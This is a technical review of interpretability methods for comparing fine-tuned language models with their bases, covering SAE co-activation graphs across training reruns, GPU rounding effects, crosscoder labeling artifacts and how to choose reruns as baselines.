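A fixed dictionary can show how one fine-tuned model differs from its base, but not whether a second run of the same fine-tuning would produce the same differences. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen and colleagues repeat the training run instead of the dictionary fit. They apply the same SAEs, trained only on the base model, to every checkpoint, so variation from refitting the SAEs can't contribute to the differences they measure.

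### Three recipes for one base model

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to write function calls, the structured requests a language model uses to operate other software. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the model to imitate 900 example calls. Direct preference optimization (DPO) used 398 pairs of correct and incorrect calls, and raised the probability of the correct call relative to the incorrect one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, had the model generate its own calls and rewarded the correct ones.

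The SFT and DPO runs used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. Here the matrices were 0.37% of the model's size. A new seed changed their starting values and, for SFT, the order of the examples. The GRPO runs trained all the weights.

### Turning activations into a graph

To compare two checkpoints, Chen and colleagues record which features are active together at two depths of the model. They run 500 passages from the Pile through a checkpoint and read the activations at the last token of each. One SAE covers layer 14 and another layer 22, each with 32,768 features, of which 50 are active at a time. For feature $i$ at layer 14 and feature $j$ at layer 22, the strength of the connection is the average product of their firing strengths:

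$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{x} z_i(x)\,z'_j(x)$$

Each passage contributes only its 2,000 largest products, out of at most 2,500 (50 × 50). The 10,000 pairs with the largest averages become the edges of the co-activation graph, $E(M)$. An edge means that two features tend to be strong on the same passages, not that one causes the other.

The distance between two checkpoints, which Chen and colleagues call displacement, is one minus the Jaccard similarity of their edge sets:

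$$D(M, M') = 1 - \frac{|E(M) \cap E(M')|}{|E(M) \cup E(M')|}$$

If training replaces 300 of the 10,000 edges, the two graphs share 9,700 edges out of 10,300, so $D$ is 0.058.

The distances between reruns of a recipe form that recipe's band. Four runs give six pairwise distances. A run lies outside the band if it is further from the base than any two reruns are from each other.

| Model and recipe | Distance between reruns | Distance from the base | Runs outside the band |
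|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, SFT, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.062 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 12 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.034 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 60 steps | 0.029–0.033 | 0.032–0.037 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

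The fifth SFT run in the first row is an earlier one that Chen and colleagues seeded differently, so they left it out of the band.

### Supervised fine-tuning makes many of the same changes each time

Two SFT models trained with the same recipe differ by more than half the distance between the base model and an SFT model, so comparing the base with a single SFT model would make the recipe's effect look more precise than it is. Still, every SFT run falls clearly outside the band of seed-to-seed variation.

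The distances also give a rough estimate of how many changes two runs share. The four SFT runs were on average 0.0594 from the base, which corresponds to about 306 replaced edges. If two runs had replaced entirely different edges, each would contain about 612 edges missing from the other. The runs were on average 0.0356 from each other, which corresponds to about 181 missing edges, so roughly 70% of the changes in one run also occur in another. For DPO at 29 steps, the same calculation gives 51%. We would expect 50% if the base were just another rerun, because all the distances would then be about equal.

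Chen and colleagues repeated the SFT experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with a different family of SAEs and with the layers, settings and decision rule fixed in advance. The smallest distance from the base was 1.72 times the largest distance between reruns. The result also held when they trained all of Qwen's weights instead of using LoRA. With the same examples and number of steps, the four models were 0.308 to 0.319 from the base and 0.095 to 0.126 from each other.

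Both experiments used function calls. Chen and colleagues note that fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can leave an easily detectable bias in a model's activations, even on unrelated text. The reproducible change may be such a bias, and a broader training set could leave a weaker one.

### What four reruns can establish

The distance from the base to the first SFT run is 17.8 standard deviations above the average distance between two reruns. Under a normal distribution, the probability of this would be practically zero, but the standard deviation comes from only six distances among four runs, and each run appears in three of them. Chen and colleagues therefore use the 17.8 only to describe the size of the gap, and derive a separate limit on the evidence.

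The null hypothesis is that the base is exchangeable with the reruns, meaning that swapping the labels on the checkpoints would leave the probabilities unchanged. A checkpoint is the odd one out if all its distances to the others are larger than every distance among the others. At most one checkpoint can meet this definition. If two did, each would have to be further than the other from any third checkpoint, which is impossible.

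With four reruns and the base, there are five candidates. Each has the same chance of being the odd one out under the null hypothesis, so the chance that it is the base is at most 1/5. In general, if all $k$ runs are outside the band,

$$p \le \frac{1}{k+1}$$

however large the gap. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 reruns, because 1/20 is 0.05. If a researcher tests only one chosen run against the band, the bound is $1/k$, or 0.25 for four runs.

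Counting pairs instead of runs would overstate the evidence. Four runs have six distances between them, so a researcher might rank the distance from the base among seven values and report a probability of 1/7, or 0.14. With 20 runs and 190 distances, the same reasoning would give 1/191, about 0.005. Neither probability follows from the null hypothesis, because distances that involve the same run aren't independent.

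After submitting the paper, Chen and colleagues trained more SFT models, bringing the band to 20. All 20 were further from the base (0.057 to 0.064) than any two were from each other (0.030 to 0.039), so $p$ is at most 1/21, or 0.048. The band was about 2.5 times as wide as with four runs. A band defined by its smallest and largest distances never narrows as runs are added, so a recipe that falls just outside a four-run band may fall inside one with more runs.

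Comparing two recipes with each other needs fewer runs. At 29 steps, the four SFT models were 0.057 to 0.062 from the base and the four DPO models 0.032 to 0.036, so the two ranges don't overlap. There are 70 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four, and only two of them put every member of one group above every member of the other. If the recipe made no difference, the probability of separate ranges would be at most

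$$\frac{2 \times 4! \times 4!}{8!} = \frac{2}{70} \approx 0.029$$

Chen and colleagues calculated this after seeing the results. The calculation is evidence that the two recipes differ, but not that SFT and DPO differ as methods, because the SFT runs also used a learning rate ten times as high, different data and a different dropout setting.

Public models rarely come with reruns. Chen and colleagues also studied Tulu 3, an open series of models built from Llama 3.1 8B, which includes one checkpoint for each stage of post-training. The SFT stage moved the graph by 0.331 and the DPO stage by 0.204. Two reinforcement learning runs that started from the same DPO model moved it by 0.042 and 0.094, and their graphs differed by 0.097. SFT and DPO therefore account for most of the movement. However, a comparison against only two runs cannot give a p-value below 1/3, and these two are not reruns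 of the same recipe because they used different algorithms.

The same kind of band would work for other measures of change, such as the divergence Chopra found between a model's SAE features before and after fine-tuning. A researcher could compare that divergence with the one between two models fine-tuned with the same recipe.

### The base is the starting point of every run

A base model isn't really exchangeable with the models trained from it, because it is their common starting point. A simple geometric example shows what this does to the comparison. Suppose that training moves every run by the same shared step of length $s$ and by its own random step of length $n$, all at right angles to each other. The two distances are then

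$$\text{base to run} = \sqrt{s^2 + n^2}, \qquad \text{run to run} = \sqrt{2}\,n$$

The two distances are equal when $s = n$, so a recipe whose shared effect is as large as its run-to-run variation would appear to change the model no more than a rerun does. If the shared effect were zero, the runs would be further from each other than from the base.

A result inside the band therefore isn't evidence that training changed nothing. In this example, any shared effect no larger than the noise would fall inside the band. Sets of edges don't follow this geometry exactly, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that their probability bound is conservative for real checkpoints. To show that training had little effect, a researcher would have to set a threshold for a negligible effect in advance and then show that the true effect is below it. Chen and colleagues didn't run such a test.

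### DPO and GRPO do not clearly leave their bands

The number of DPO runs outside the band went from three to one and back to three as training lengthened from 12 to 29 to 60 steps. The average distance from the base hardly changed (0.0327, 0.0329 and 0.0342). These distances are so close to the edge of the band that small differences can decide whether a run counts as outside it.

The DPO band may also be too narrow, because its reruns all saw the training pairs in the same order. Chen and colleagues trained four more models for 29 steps, each with the pairs in a different order. Their distances from the base were similar, but none was outside its own band. On other measures of change, between zero and three of the four original 29-step models were outside the band, so DPO's effect remains unresolved.

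All five GRPO runs were inside the band, but the training clearly improved accuracy, which rose from 53% to about 89% on 100 held-out function-calling problems. SFT had the clearest effect on the graph, but its effect on accuracy was less certain. It reached 64%, and the confidence interval for its gain included zero.

GRPO improved behaviour, and it may also have changed the model's internals in ways this comparison missed. Accuracy was measured on function-calling prompts, but the graph was built from general text, where a model trained on function calls may behave much as before. Chen and colleagues tried building the graph from function-calling prompts, but the distances between GRPO reruns then varied about 25 times as much. That variation hid even SFT's effect, so the test couldn't have detected a GRPO effect of similar size.

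The GRPO band also combines runs that range from 100 to 300 steps and one run with a modified reward. This probably makes the band wider than one from exact reruns, so a real effect is more likely to fall inside it.

### Another GPU can move the graph as far as a rerun

Chen and colleagues originally reported that DPO's effect grew with training. No runs fell outside the band at 12 steps, two did at 29 and four did at 60. They withdrew this result after finding that they had built the base graph on one type of GPU and the DPO graphs on others.

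Rebuilding a graph on a different type of GPU moved it by 0.030 to 0.037, although the weights, text, SAEs and code were the same. Two SFT reruns are 0.034 to 0.038 apart, so changing the hardware had about the same effect as repeating the training. All four graphs tested came out identical when rebuilt on their original type of GPU, which rules out ordinary variation between builds. The table above uses only graphs built on Nvidia H200s.

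The difference arises because computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum can affect the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Many models use the 16-bit format BF16, in which the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 and adding the small numbers one at a time gives 1, because each sum rounds back down to 1. With 32-bit numbers, both orders give the same result.

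Different GPUs add numbers in different orders. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain that the software chooses a different matrix multiplication routine for each type of GPU, and that the GPUs' specialised multiplication circuits also round differently. They ran seven multiplications of different shapes on three types of GPU, using the same inputs, 32-bit arithmetic and standard routines. None produced identical results on all three, but the differences were at most about five millionths of the output's scale, far smaller than BF16 rounding errors.

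Tiny numerical differences can have large effects when a calculation ends in a choice. Yuan and colleagues tested a reasoning model on problems from a mathematics competition while varying the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size. The model always output its most probable next token, so its answers should have been the same in every configuration. The standard deviation of its accuracy across 12 configurations was about 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

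The co-activation graph involves a similar choice, because only the 10,000 strongest pairs become edges. Chen and colleagues suspect that rounding changes the order of pairs near this cutoff. Replacing the mismatched base graph changed the distances to the SFT models by less than 0.002, even though the two base graphs were 0.037 apart. This fits their explanation, because it could happen if any small disturbance, whether from hardware or training, mostly affects the same pairs near the cutoff.

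Such an effect could also explain why DPO's distance from the base barely grew with training. The distance was between 0.032 and 0.037 at every training length, within the range that changing the GPU produces without any training. If small random changes to the base model's activations also moved the graph by about 0.03, we could infer little about training from distances near that value.

Using one type of GPU removes the hardware difference between graphs, but some numerical variation from training remains. Two DPO runs with the same seed and identical batches agreed exactly for five steps and then diverged. A rerun therefore differs from the original because of rounding as well as its seed.

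An apparent hardware effect can also come from the date in the prompt. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 includes the current date, so the prompt changes when a test runs past midnight. Cooper and colleagues found that this could make up to 37.6% of prompts produce different answers on different GPUs when the answers would otherwise have agreed. They fixed the date before comparing the hardware.

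### Some apparent effects are already in the base model

Researchers who examine only a post-trained model can mistake a property inherited from the base model for an effect of post-training. In the GRPO model, the connections are far more concentrated than expected by chance. The top 1% of active layer-22 features, about 22 of them, receive 42.9% of the total connection weight, compared with about 33% if the weights were randomly reassigned among the edges.

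Little of this concentration can be attributed to reinforcement learning, because the top 1% already receive 42.7% in the base model and GRPO changed that share by only 0.2 percentage points. Chen and colleagues call this comparison the matched-base control. They compute the same statistic on the base model, using the same SAEs and text, and credit training only with the change. Comparing with random weights tests whether the concentration is a coincidence, but not where it came from.

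Researchers sometimes use the average number of active features to test whether training makes a model's representations sparser. This test can't detect a change with these TopK SAEs, because their design fixes the average at 50 for the base model and every post-trained model.

Calculating the top 1% from all features instead of only active ones can create another false effect. The top 1% of all features receive 71.1% of the connection weight in Qwen3-1.7B and 84.0% in the larger Qwen3-8B, but the larger model's dictionary has twice as many features, so its top 1% contains about 655 features instead of 328. Among active features only, the top 1% receive 42.7% in the smaller model and 35.2% in the larger one.

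### Random directions detect the same change

The SFT result doesn't depend on the features the SAEs learned. Chen and colleagues replaced the SAE encoders with 32,768 random directions, kept about 50 active at a time and rebuilt the graphs. Measured against the variation among GRPO runs, SFT's shift was 16.4 standard deviations with random directions and 15.9 with the trained SAEs, while GRPO's shift remained undetectable.

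However, they used only one set of random directions, and a single random control can be misleading. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) disables randomly chosen attention heads, the components that let a transformer draw on earlier tokens, as a control. On Pythia 1B, the first random choice of heads gave a score of 36%, while eight more choices averaged 8%, with a maximum of 28%. For the other two models, the first choice was within the normal range.

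Measures that don't use a dictionary give stronger support. Chen and colleagues compared the layer-22 activations directly in two ways, and in both comparisons all 20 LoRA models and all four fully trained SFT models fell outside their bands. SFT therefore changes the activations reproducibly. Detecting this change doesn't show whether the SAE's features are meaningful, and only the trained SAE can suggest which concepts the change involves.

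### The graph changed, but the mechanism may not have

With the trained SAEs, 138 edges appeared in the base graph and all six GRPO graphs but not in the graph of the first SFT model. Of these, 86 led to a single layer-22 feature that fires on numbers, spaces and markup. Some of the layer-14 features that lost the most connections fire on boilerplate text, such as cookie notices. One possible explanation is that SFT taught the model to give such text less weight.

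If SFT had weakened these connections, removing the layer-14 features should affect the layer-22 feature less in the SFT model than in the base model. When Chen and colleagues removed them, the layer-22 feature became stronger, by 4.9% in the base model and 5.7% in the SFT model. The influence was therefore no weaker after SFT, and its sign was the opposite of what the graph suggests. The tendency of two features to appear together can weaken without any change in how one affects the other.

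They also ran a larger test with criteria fixed in advance. From the edges that differed between the two graphs, they collected the layer-14 features specific to the SFT graph, $S_{\text{SFT}}$, and those specific to the base graph, $S_{\text{base}}$. They replaced each group's contribution with its contribution on a different passage and measured the change in the model's predictions, $\Delta$. If SFT had given its own features a new role, their advantage over the base's features should be larger in the SFT model than in the base model:

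$$I = \left[\Delta(\text{SFT}, S_{\text{SFT}}) - \Delta(\text{SFT}, S_{\text{base}})\right] - \left[\Delta(\text{base}, S_{\text{SFT}}) - \Delta(\text{base}, S_{\text{base}})\right]$$

Subtracting the second bracket matters because a feature can be important in both models. On 4,816 new passages, replacing the SFT-specific features changed the SFT model's predictions 12 times as much on average as replacing random features that fire about equally often. The ratio of the medians was only 3.5, so a minority of passages accounted for much of the effect. The features clearly influence the SFT model's output, but this result alone doesn't show that SFT gave them that influence.

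$I$ was −0.016 with the full 10,000 edges and −0.027 with the strongest 5,000, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. A positive $I$ would have indicated a new role for the SFT-specific features, but relative to the base-specific ones, they mattered slightly less after SFT than before. With only 2,000 edges, the base-specific features had less effect on the base model than random ones, so the test failed its validity check. Chen and colleagues classified the overall result as mixed and stopped describing the change as "rewiring".

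## Crosscoders that compare a base model with itself

Repeating a training run, as Chen and colleagues did, shows how much a result varies by chance but can't reveal an error that is the same in every run. Crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders fitted jointly to two models, provide clear examples. Some of the features they mark as specific to one model come from the training loss or from the way the data is paired.

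### How a crosscoder labels a feature

A crosscoder takes the activations of both models on the same text and gives each feature one firing strength for the pair. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in 2024. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, write it for a base model and its chat version as

$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}} + b_j\right)$$

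$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

Each feature has two decoder vectors, one for each model, so nobody has to match features afterwards. If only the chat model uses a feature, its base vector does nothing to improve the reconstruction and should shrink towards zero. Researchers therefore label features by the relative length of the two vectors:

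$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert\right)} + 1\right)$$

Minder and colleagues call a feature chat-only if $\Delta_j$ is at least 0.9, which means its base vector is at most a fifth as long as its chat vector. They call a feature shared if $\Delta_j$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and base-only if it is at most 0.1.

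### Two ways to mislabel a shared feature

The original crosscoder uses an L1 penalty that multiplies each firing strength by the summed lengths of the two decoder vectors, $f_j(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert)$. Minder and colleagues found that this penalty can make a feature seem to exist only in the chat model when the base model has it too.

They call the first problem complete shrinkage. It affects features that are present in both models but weaker in the base model. Suppose that a feature with a firing strength of 1 should add a vector of length 1 to the chat activations and one of length 0.3 to the base activations, and that each unit of length costs 0.6. A base vector of length $n$ then contributes

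$$(0.3 - n)^2 + 0.6\,n$$

to the loss, which is lowest at $n = 0$. The same calculation for the chat vector gives a best length of 0.7. The true lengths correspond to a $\Delta_j$ of 0.85, but the trained crosscoder reports 1.

The second problem, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature. If the concept has a vector of length 1 in both models, a single shared feature with a firing strength of 1 has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Two separate features have a total penalty of (0 + 1) + (1 + 0) = 2 and reconstruct both models just as well, so the loss does not favor the shared feature.

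Splitting a concept into one feature per model can even take one fewer feature when the concept is active on overlapping but different sets of tokens in the two models. The clearest description would use three features, one for tokens where the concept is active in both models and one for each model's remaining tokens. Two features, one per model, achieve the same loss, but the chat-only feature then fires on many tokens where the base model also represents the concept.

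### Latent scaling and the BatchTopK remedy

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues test whether a supposedly chat-only feature can explain anything in the base model. Their method, latent scaling, finds the factor $\beta$ by which to multiply the feature's contribution so that it best fits a target $y$:

$$\beta_j = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_i \rVert^2$$

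They compute this factor for two targets in each model and divide the base factor by the chat factor. For the error ratio $\nu^{\varepsilon}$, the target is what the reconstruction leaves out when it doesn't include feature $j$. A high value suggests complete shrinkage. The ratio is 0.3 in the example above, because the base error contains 0.3 units of the feature and the chat error contains 1. For the reconstruction ratio $\nu^r$, the target is the reconstruction itself. A high value means that other features already represent the concept in the base model, which suggests decoupling. Minder and colleagues count a feature as truly chat-specific if $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ is below 0.2 and $\nu^r$ is below 0.5.

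They applied the check to two crosscoders, each with 73,728 features, trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. One used the L1 penalty and the other used BatchTopK, and both had about 100 active features per token.

| Label | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Most of the 3,176 chat-only features in the L1 crosscoder failed the check. Some had an error ratio of about 0.5, and many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared features. Minder and colleagues also found 109 pairs in which a chat-only feature and a base-only feature had nearly the same direction (cosine above 0.9). In about 60% of these pairs, the two features fired strongly on mostly different text, so some pairs may reflect a real difference in when the two models use a concept.

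BatchTopK avoids most of the problem because it does not penalize the length of decoder vectors. It also limits the number of active features, and a split concept uses two of them where a shared feature would use one. Most of its 134 chat-only features passed the check. Minder and colleagues also compared the 3,176 L1 features with the 3,176 BatchTopK features that had the highest $\Delta_j$. At every cutoff they tried, more of the BatchTopK features passed.

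The label also predicted influence on behaviour better under BatchTopK than under L1. Minder and colleagues added features from these sets to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and compared the predictions with the chat model's own. Near the start of a response, the half of the BatchTopK features with the higher $\Delta_j$ closed 50% of the gap in predictions, measured by KL divergence, and the other half closed 6%. Under L1, the half with the lower $\Delta_j$ closed more of the gap.

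The count of 134 is also biased, because BatchTopK favours shared features. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model (1.2 in total) is chosen over a chat-only feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one. Minder and colleagues tried selecting features separately for each model, which removed this preference and produced more chat-only features. But decoupling also increased, and the number that passed the check did not rise.

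Changing the sparsity rule cut the number of chat-only features by a factor of 24, with both language models unchanged. Training the L1 crosscoder with more seeds would probably not have exposed the problem, because its penalty is the same at every seed. Minder and colleagues found similar artifacts in crosscoders for two Llama 3 models and in a smaller Gemma crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained for *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*.

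### The same model on both sides

A more direct test is to train a crosscoder on two sets of activations from the same model, so that any feature specific to one side must come from the method or the data. Fujisawa and Kondo did this in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, as a control for comparing Qwen3-4B with a version trained on maths by GRPO, using LoRA. The score they use to select features is also called $\nu$, but it is high for features specific to one side, whereas Minder and colleagues' ratios are low for such features.

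| Side A | Side B | Features specific to one side | Recur across crosscoder seeds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | GRPO model | the reference number | yes |
| Base model | Base model, identical activations | none in any of 12 crosscoders | nothing to test |
| Base model | Base model, other half of the data | 50 to 200 times the reference | yes, to a similar degree |

Fujisawa and Kondo removed the features found in the real comparison in a paired test with 100 cases, and detected no effect on the task beyond that of removing random features of matched magnitude. The features had nonetheless passed a reproducibility check across seeds, which many researchers would take as a sign that they reflect what GRPO taught the model.

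A test of this size can miss a modest effect. Suppose the outcome was whether the model solved each of 100 problems. If removing the selected features changed only a few results, at least six would have to change, all in the same direction, to reach the usual 5% level (2 × 0.5⁶ = 0.03). If 20 results changed, about 15 would have to change in the same direction. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the features are irrelevant to maths, but it gives no support to the claim that they produce the improvement.

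The result for disjoint halves follows from how a crosscoder pairs its inputs. Suppose 1% of tokens belong to court citations. When the two sides receive unrelated text, both have a citation in only about one pair in 10,000. When active, a shared citation feature would almost always add the citation direction to a side that has no citation. The crosscoder reconstructs the data better with one citation feature for side A and another for side B, even though the same model represents citations the same way on both sides.

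Such features can recur across seeds because the model represents citations and the data contains many of them. The feature exists, and the crosscoder's only error is in which side it assigns the feature to. If the real comparison had produced 20 one-sided features, the control would have produced 1,000 to 4,000, and these would have passed a seed check about as easily.

Disjoint halves are an extreme case, and Fujisawa and Kondo don't claim that their GRPO comparison has the same problem. Its two sides were paired, and it produced far fewer one-sided features. They consider those features consistent with a general drift in activations between the two models. Such a drift would be a real difference, but it wouldn't necessarily help with maths. Only rerunning GRPO could show whether the recipe causes the same drift each time.

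### Why more seeds cannot remove a bias

Suppose that the laboratory trains five crosscoders on P and Q and finds 3,050, 3,110, 3,080, 3,020 and 3,090 features specific to Q. The count in run $s$ is

$$N_s = D + b + e_s$$

where $D$ is the number that reflects a real difference, $b$ is the number that the method adds every time, and $e_s$ is the random error of that run. The average is 3,070, with a standard error of about 16. More seeds would make the standard error smaller still, but they would only give a better estimate of $D + b$. If the penalty produces 2,900 of these features, the real difference is about 170, and nothing in the five counts would reveal this.

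Comparing P with itself sets $D$ to zero and leaves $b$. This control measures the right $b$ only if it produces the same kind of error as the real comparison, and identical activations may be too easy a test. Minder and colleagues start both sides of their crosscoders from the same weights, and a shared start of this kind probably inflated the match rates for pruned models. If the activations were also identical, both sides would receive the same update at every step, so each feature's two decoder vectors would stay equal throughout training. If Fujisawa and Kondo's crosscoders also started from shared weights, their result of zero in all 12 was guaranteed.

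Complete shrinkage also can't occur with identical activations, because it requires a feature to be weaker on one side. A crosscoder with a strong L1 penalty could therefore pass this control and still mislabel hundreds of features once the chat model amplifies some of them. The laboratory would also need latent scaling or a harder control in which one side is a slightly altered copy of P's activations.

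Latent decoupling could appear even with identical activations, because splitting a shared feature in two does not increase the L1 penalty. Fujisawa and Kondo's control did not show it, possibly because they used a crosscoder they describe as "joint-norm". If this means that the sparsity rule uses the length of the vector formed by concatenating the two decoder vectors, splitting would increase the penalty. A shared feature with two vectors of length 1 would have a penalty of $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$, while two separate features would have a total penalty of 2.

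### Reserving features for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, warn of the opposite problem, that a standard crosscoder can miss real differences because its loss favours features that help reconstruct both models. Before training, their dedicated feature crosscoder divides the dictionary into features that can reconstruct only model A, features that can reconstruct only model B, and shared features. An exclusive feature's decoder vector for the other model is fixed at zero.

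An earlier attempt at the same problem, in the Transformer Circuits Thread, applied a weaker sparsity penalty to a small, designated group of shared features to make the remaining exclusive features easier to interpret.

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. To test a feature, they steered the model by adding the feature's direction to its activations, or subtracting it, as the model generated text.

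| Model | Exclusive feature | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Adding it produces propaganda-like answers, and subtracting it makes answers about Tiananmen Square more truthful |
| Llama 3.1 8B | American exceptionalism | Adding it produces assertions of American superiority |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Copyright refusal | Subtracting it stops refusals, and adding it makes the model refuse even a sandwich recipe |

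They also found the Communist Party feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. That model was built from a version of Qwen3-8B, so this is a weaker replication than finding the feature in an independently trained model would be.

To check exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate each feature. They then steered both models, and a language model rated how similar the effects were. The political and copyright features all scored 5 out of 5 for exclusivity. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that the models differ in representation. Llama may well contain information about the Communist Party's positions, but it has no single direction that corresponds to Qwen's.

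### False positives and the case for accepting them

Because no one knows which concepts are exclusive to one of the real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken also built synthetic data from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. The dedicated design recovered more of these 102 than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary had fewer than 2,048 features. It also usually produced more false positives, which were either shared concepts labelled as exclusive or features that matched no concept.

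Averaging these results over five seeds did not eliminate the false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken could identify them only because they knew the true concepts. Some false positives are unavoidable whenever the reserved groups are too large. If a dictionary reserved 102 features for each simulated model, only 51 could represent different concepts exclusive to that model. The other 51 would have to be duplicates, dead features or false positives.

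They argue that a safety audit should accept this trade-off because missing a dangerous feature is worse than flagging a harmless one, which later tests can discard. They therefore propose the method as a first screen, and say that most of the exclusive features they found do not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour.

The argument is reasonable for a search that ends in a few well-tested features, but it depends on those tests. An interpretability score can remove features that match no concept, but not a shared concept mislabeled as exclusive, which may be easy to explain and have a clear effect when steered. Of the checks described here, only the transfer test could catch that error. The argument also doesn't justify using the number of exclusive features to measure how much two models differ. In the comparison of GPT-OSS with DeepSeek, each model had 6,554 exclusive features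 because the researchers had reserved 5% of the dictionary for it.

### Which controls the dedicated design has had

Jiralerspong and Bricken retrained the Llama and Qwen crosscoder with two more seeds. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in all three runs. The American exceptionalism feature appeared in two of the three, as did narrower features about subjects such as Taiwan and Hong Kong. Jiralerspong and Bricken also give a count of four out of five for American exceptionalism. This count probably includes two crosscoders with smaller reserved groups, since both of those found the feature.

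Reseeding, steering and the transfer test all start by comparing two different models, so none of them shows what results the method would produce if the models were identical. A crosscoder with the same 5% groups, trained on two copies of Llama, would still label 6,554 features as exclusive to each copy. The laboratory could run these features through the same automated filters and count how many pass.

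Pairing errors also need a control. Llama and Qwen split text into different tokens, so Jiralerspong and Bricken match stretches of identical text, much as SharedSAE does, and keep the last token of each stretch. This alignment succeeded for 99.2% of 1,000 test passages, so an error on the scale of the disjoint halves is unlikely. But the last token of a stretch may play a different role in each model, and a consistent mismatch of this kind would recur at every seed.

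In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) used a crosscoder with dedicated features to compare Qwen2.5-3B before and after reinforcement learning. They report that a small set of features specific to the trained model mediates its ability to call tools. This contrasts with Fujisawa and Kondo's result, but the model, the task and the type of crosscoder all differ, so both findings could be correct.

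Jiralerspong and Bricken also expect difficulty in comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version. In preliminary experiments they encountered "mirror features", which appear to resemble the split pairs that Minder and colleagues found. A feature could therefore have a strong effect on the fine-tuned model's tool use and still have an unnoticed counterpart in the base model. Testing whether the feature can explain anything in the base model's activations, as latent scaling does, would help to show whether it is unique to the fine-tuned model.

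## How to estimate the baseline and test a difference against it

Researchers can repeat the evaluation, the dictionary fit or the language model's training, and each choice supports a different conclusion. The table compares the main designs.

| Study | Repeated step | Held fixed | Seeds | What the design can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* | evaluation | one trained SAE | 5 | how much a score varies without any retraining |
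| Paulo and Belrose | SAE fit | language model, text and its order | 9 on Pythia, 2 on Llama | how well two fits to one model agree |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | SAE fit | language model, text and its order | 96 | how often each feature recurs |
| Borobia and colleagues | SAE fit, for each pruned version | language model | 3 to 5 | how well refits agree, but not what pruning changed, because comparisons across versions all use seed 0 |
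| *Retraining Is the Confound* | warm-started retraining | base model | 11 or 12 per layer | how far retraining alone moves the features |
| Wang and colleagues | SAE fit, and training of Pythia | text and SAE recipe | 1 extra of each | how Mamba compares with one refit and one rerun, without an error bar |
| Chen and colleagues | post-training | base model and SAEs | 4 or 5 per recipe, later 20 for SFT | whether a recipe moves the graph further than its reruns differ |
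| Fujisawa and Kondo | crosscoder fit, same model on both sides | language model | 12 | which one-sided features appear when the models are identical |
| Minder and colleagues | none (they changed the sparsity rule) | both language models | 1 per rule | that the rule itself creates chat-only labels |

### Choosing what to repeat

Researchers should first write down their claim, because it determines which step to repeat. To claim that the activations of two particular models differ, they need several dictionaries for each model. To claim that a change of training data caused the difference, they need several models trained on each data set. To find out only which of two finished SAEs scores higher on a benchmark, they just need to repeat the evaluation.

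The repeated runs must vary everything the claim is supposed to hold across, and changing the seed doesn't always do that. In the first SFT model that Chen and colleagues trained, the seed controlled the order of the examples but not the starting values of the LoRA matrices. For the later runs, they set the seed before building the model, so that it changed both.

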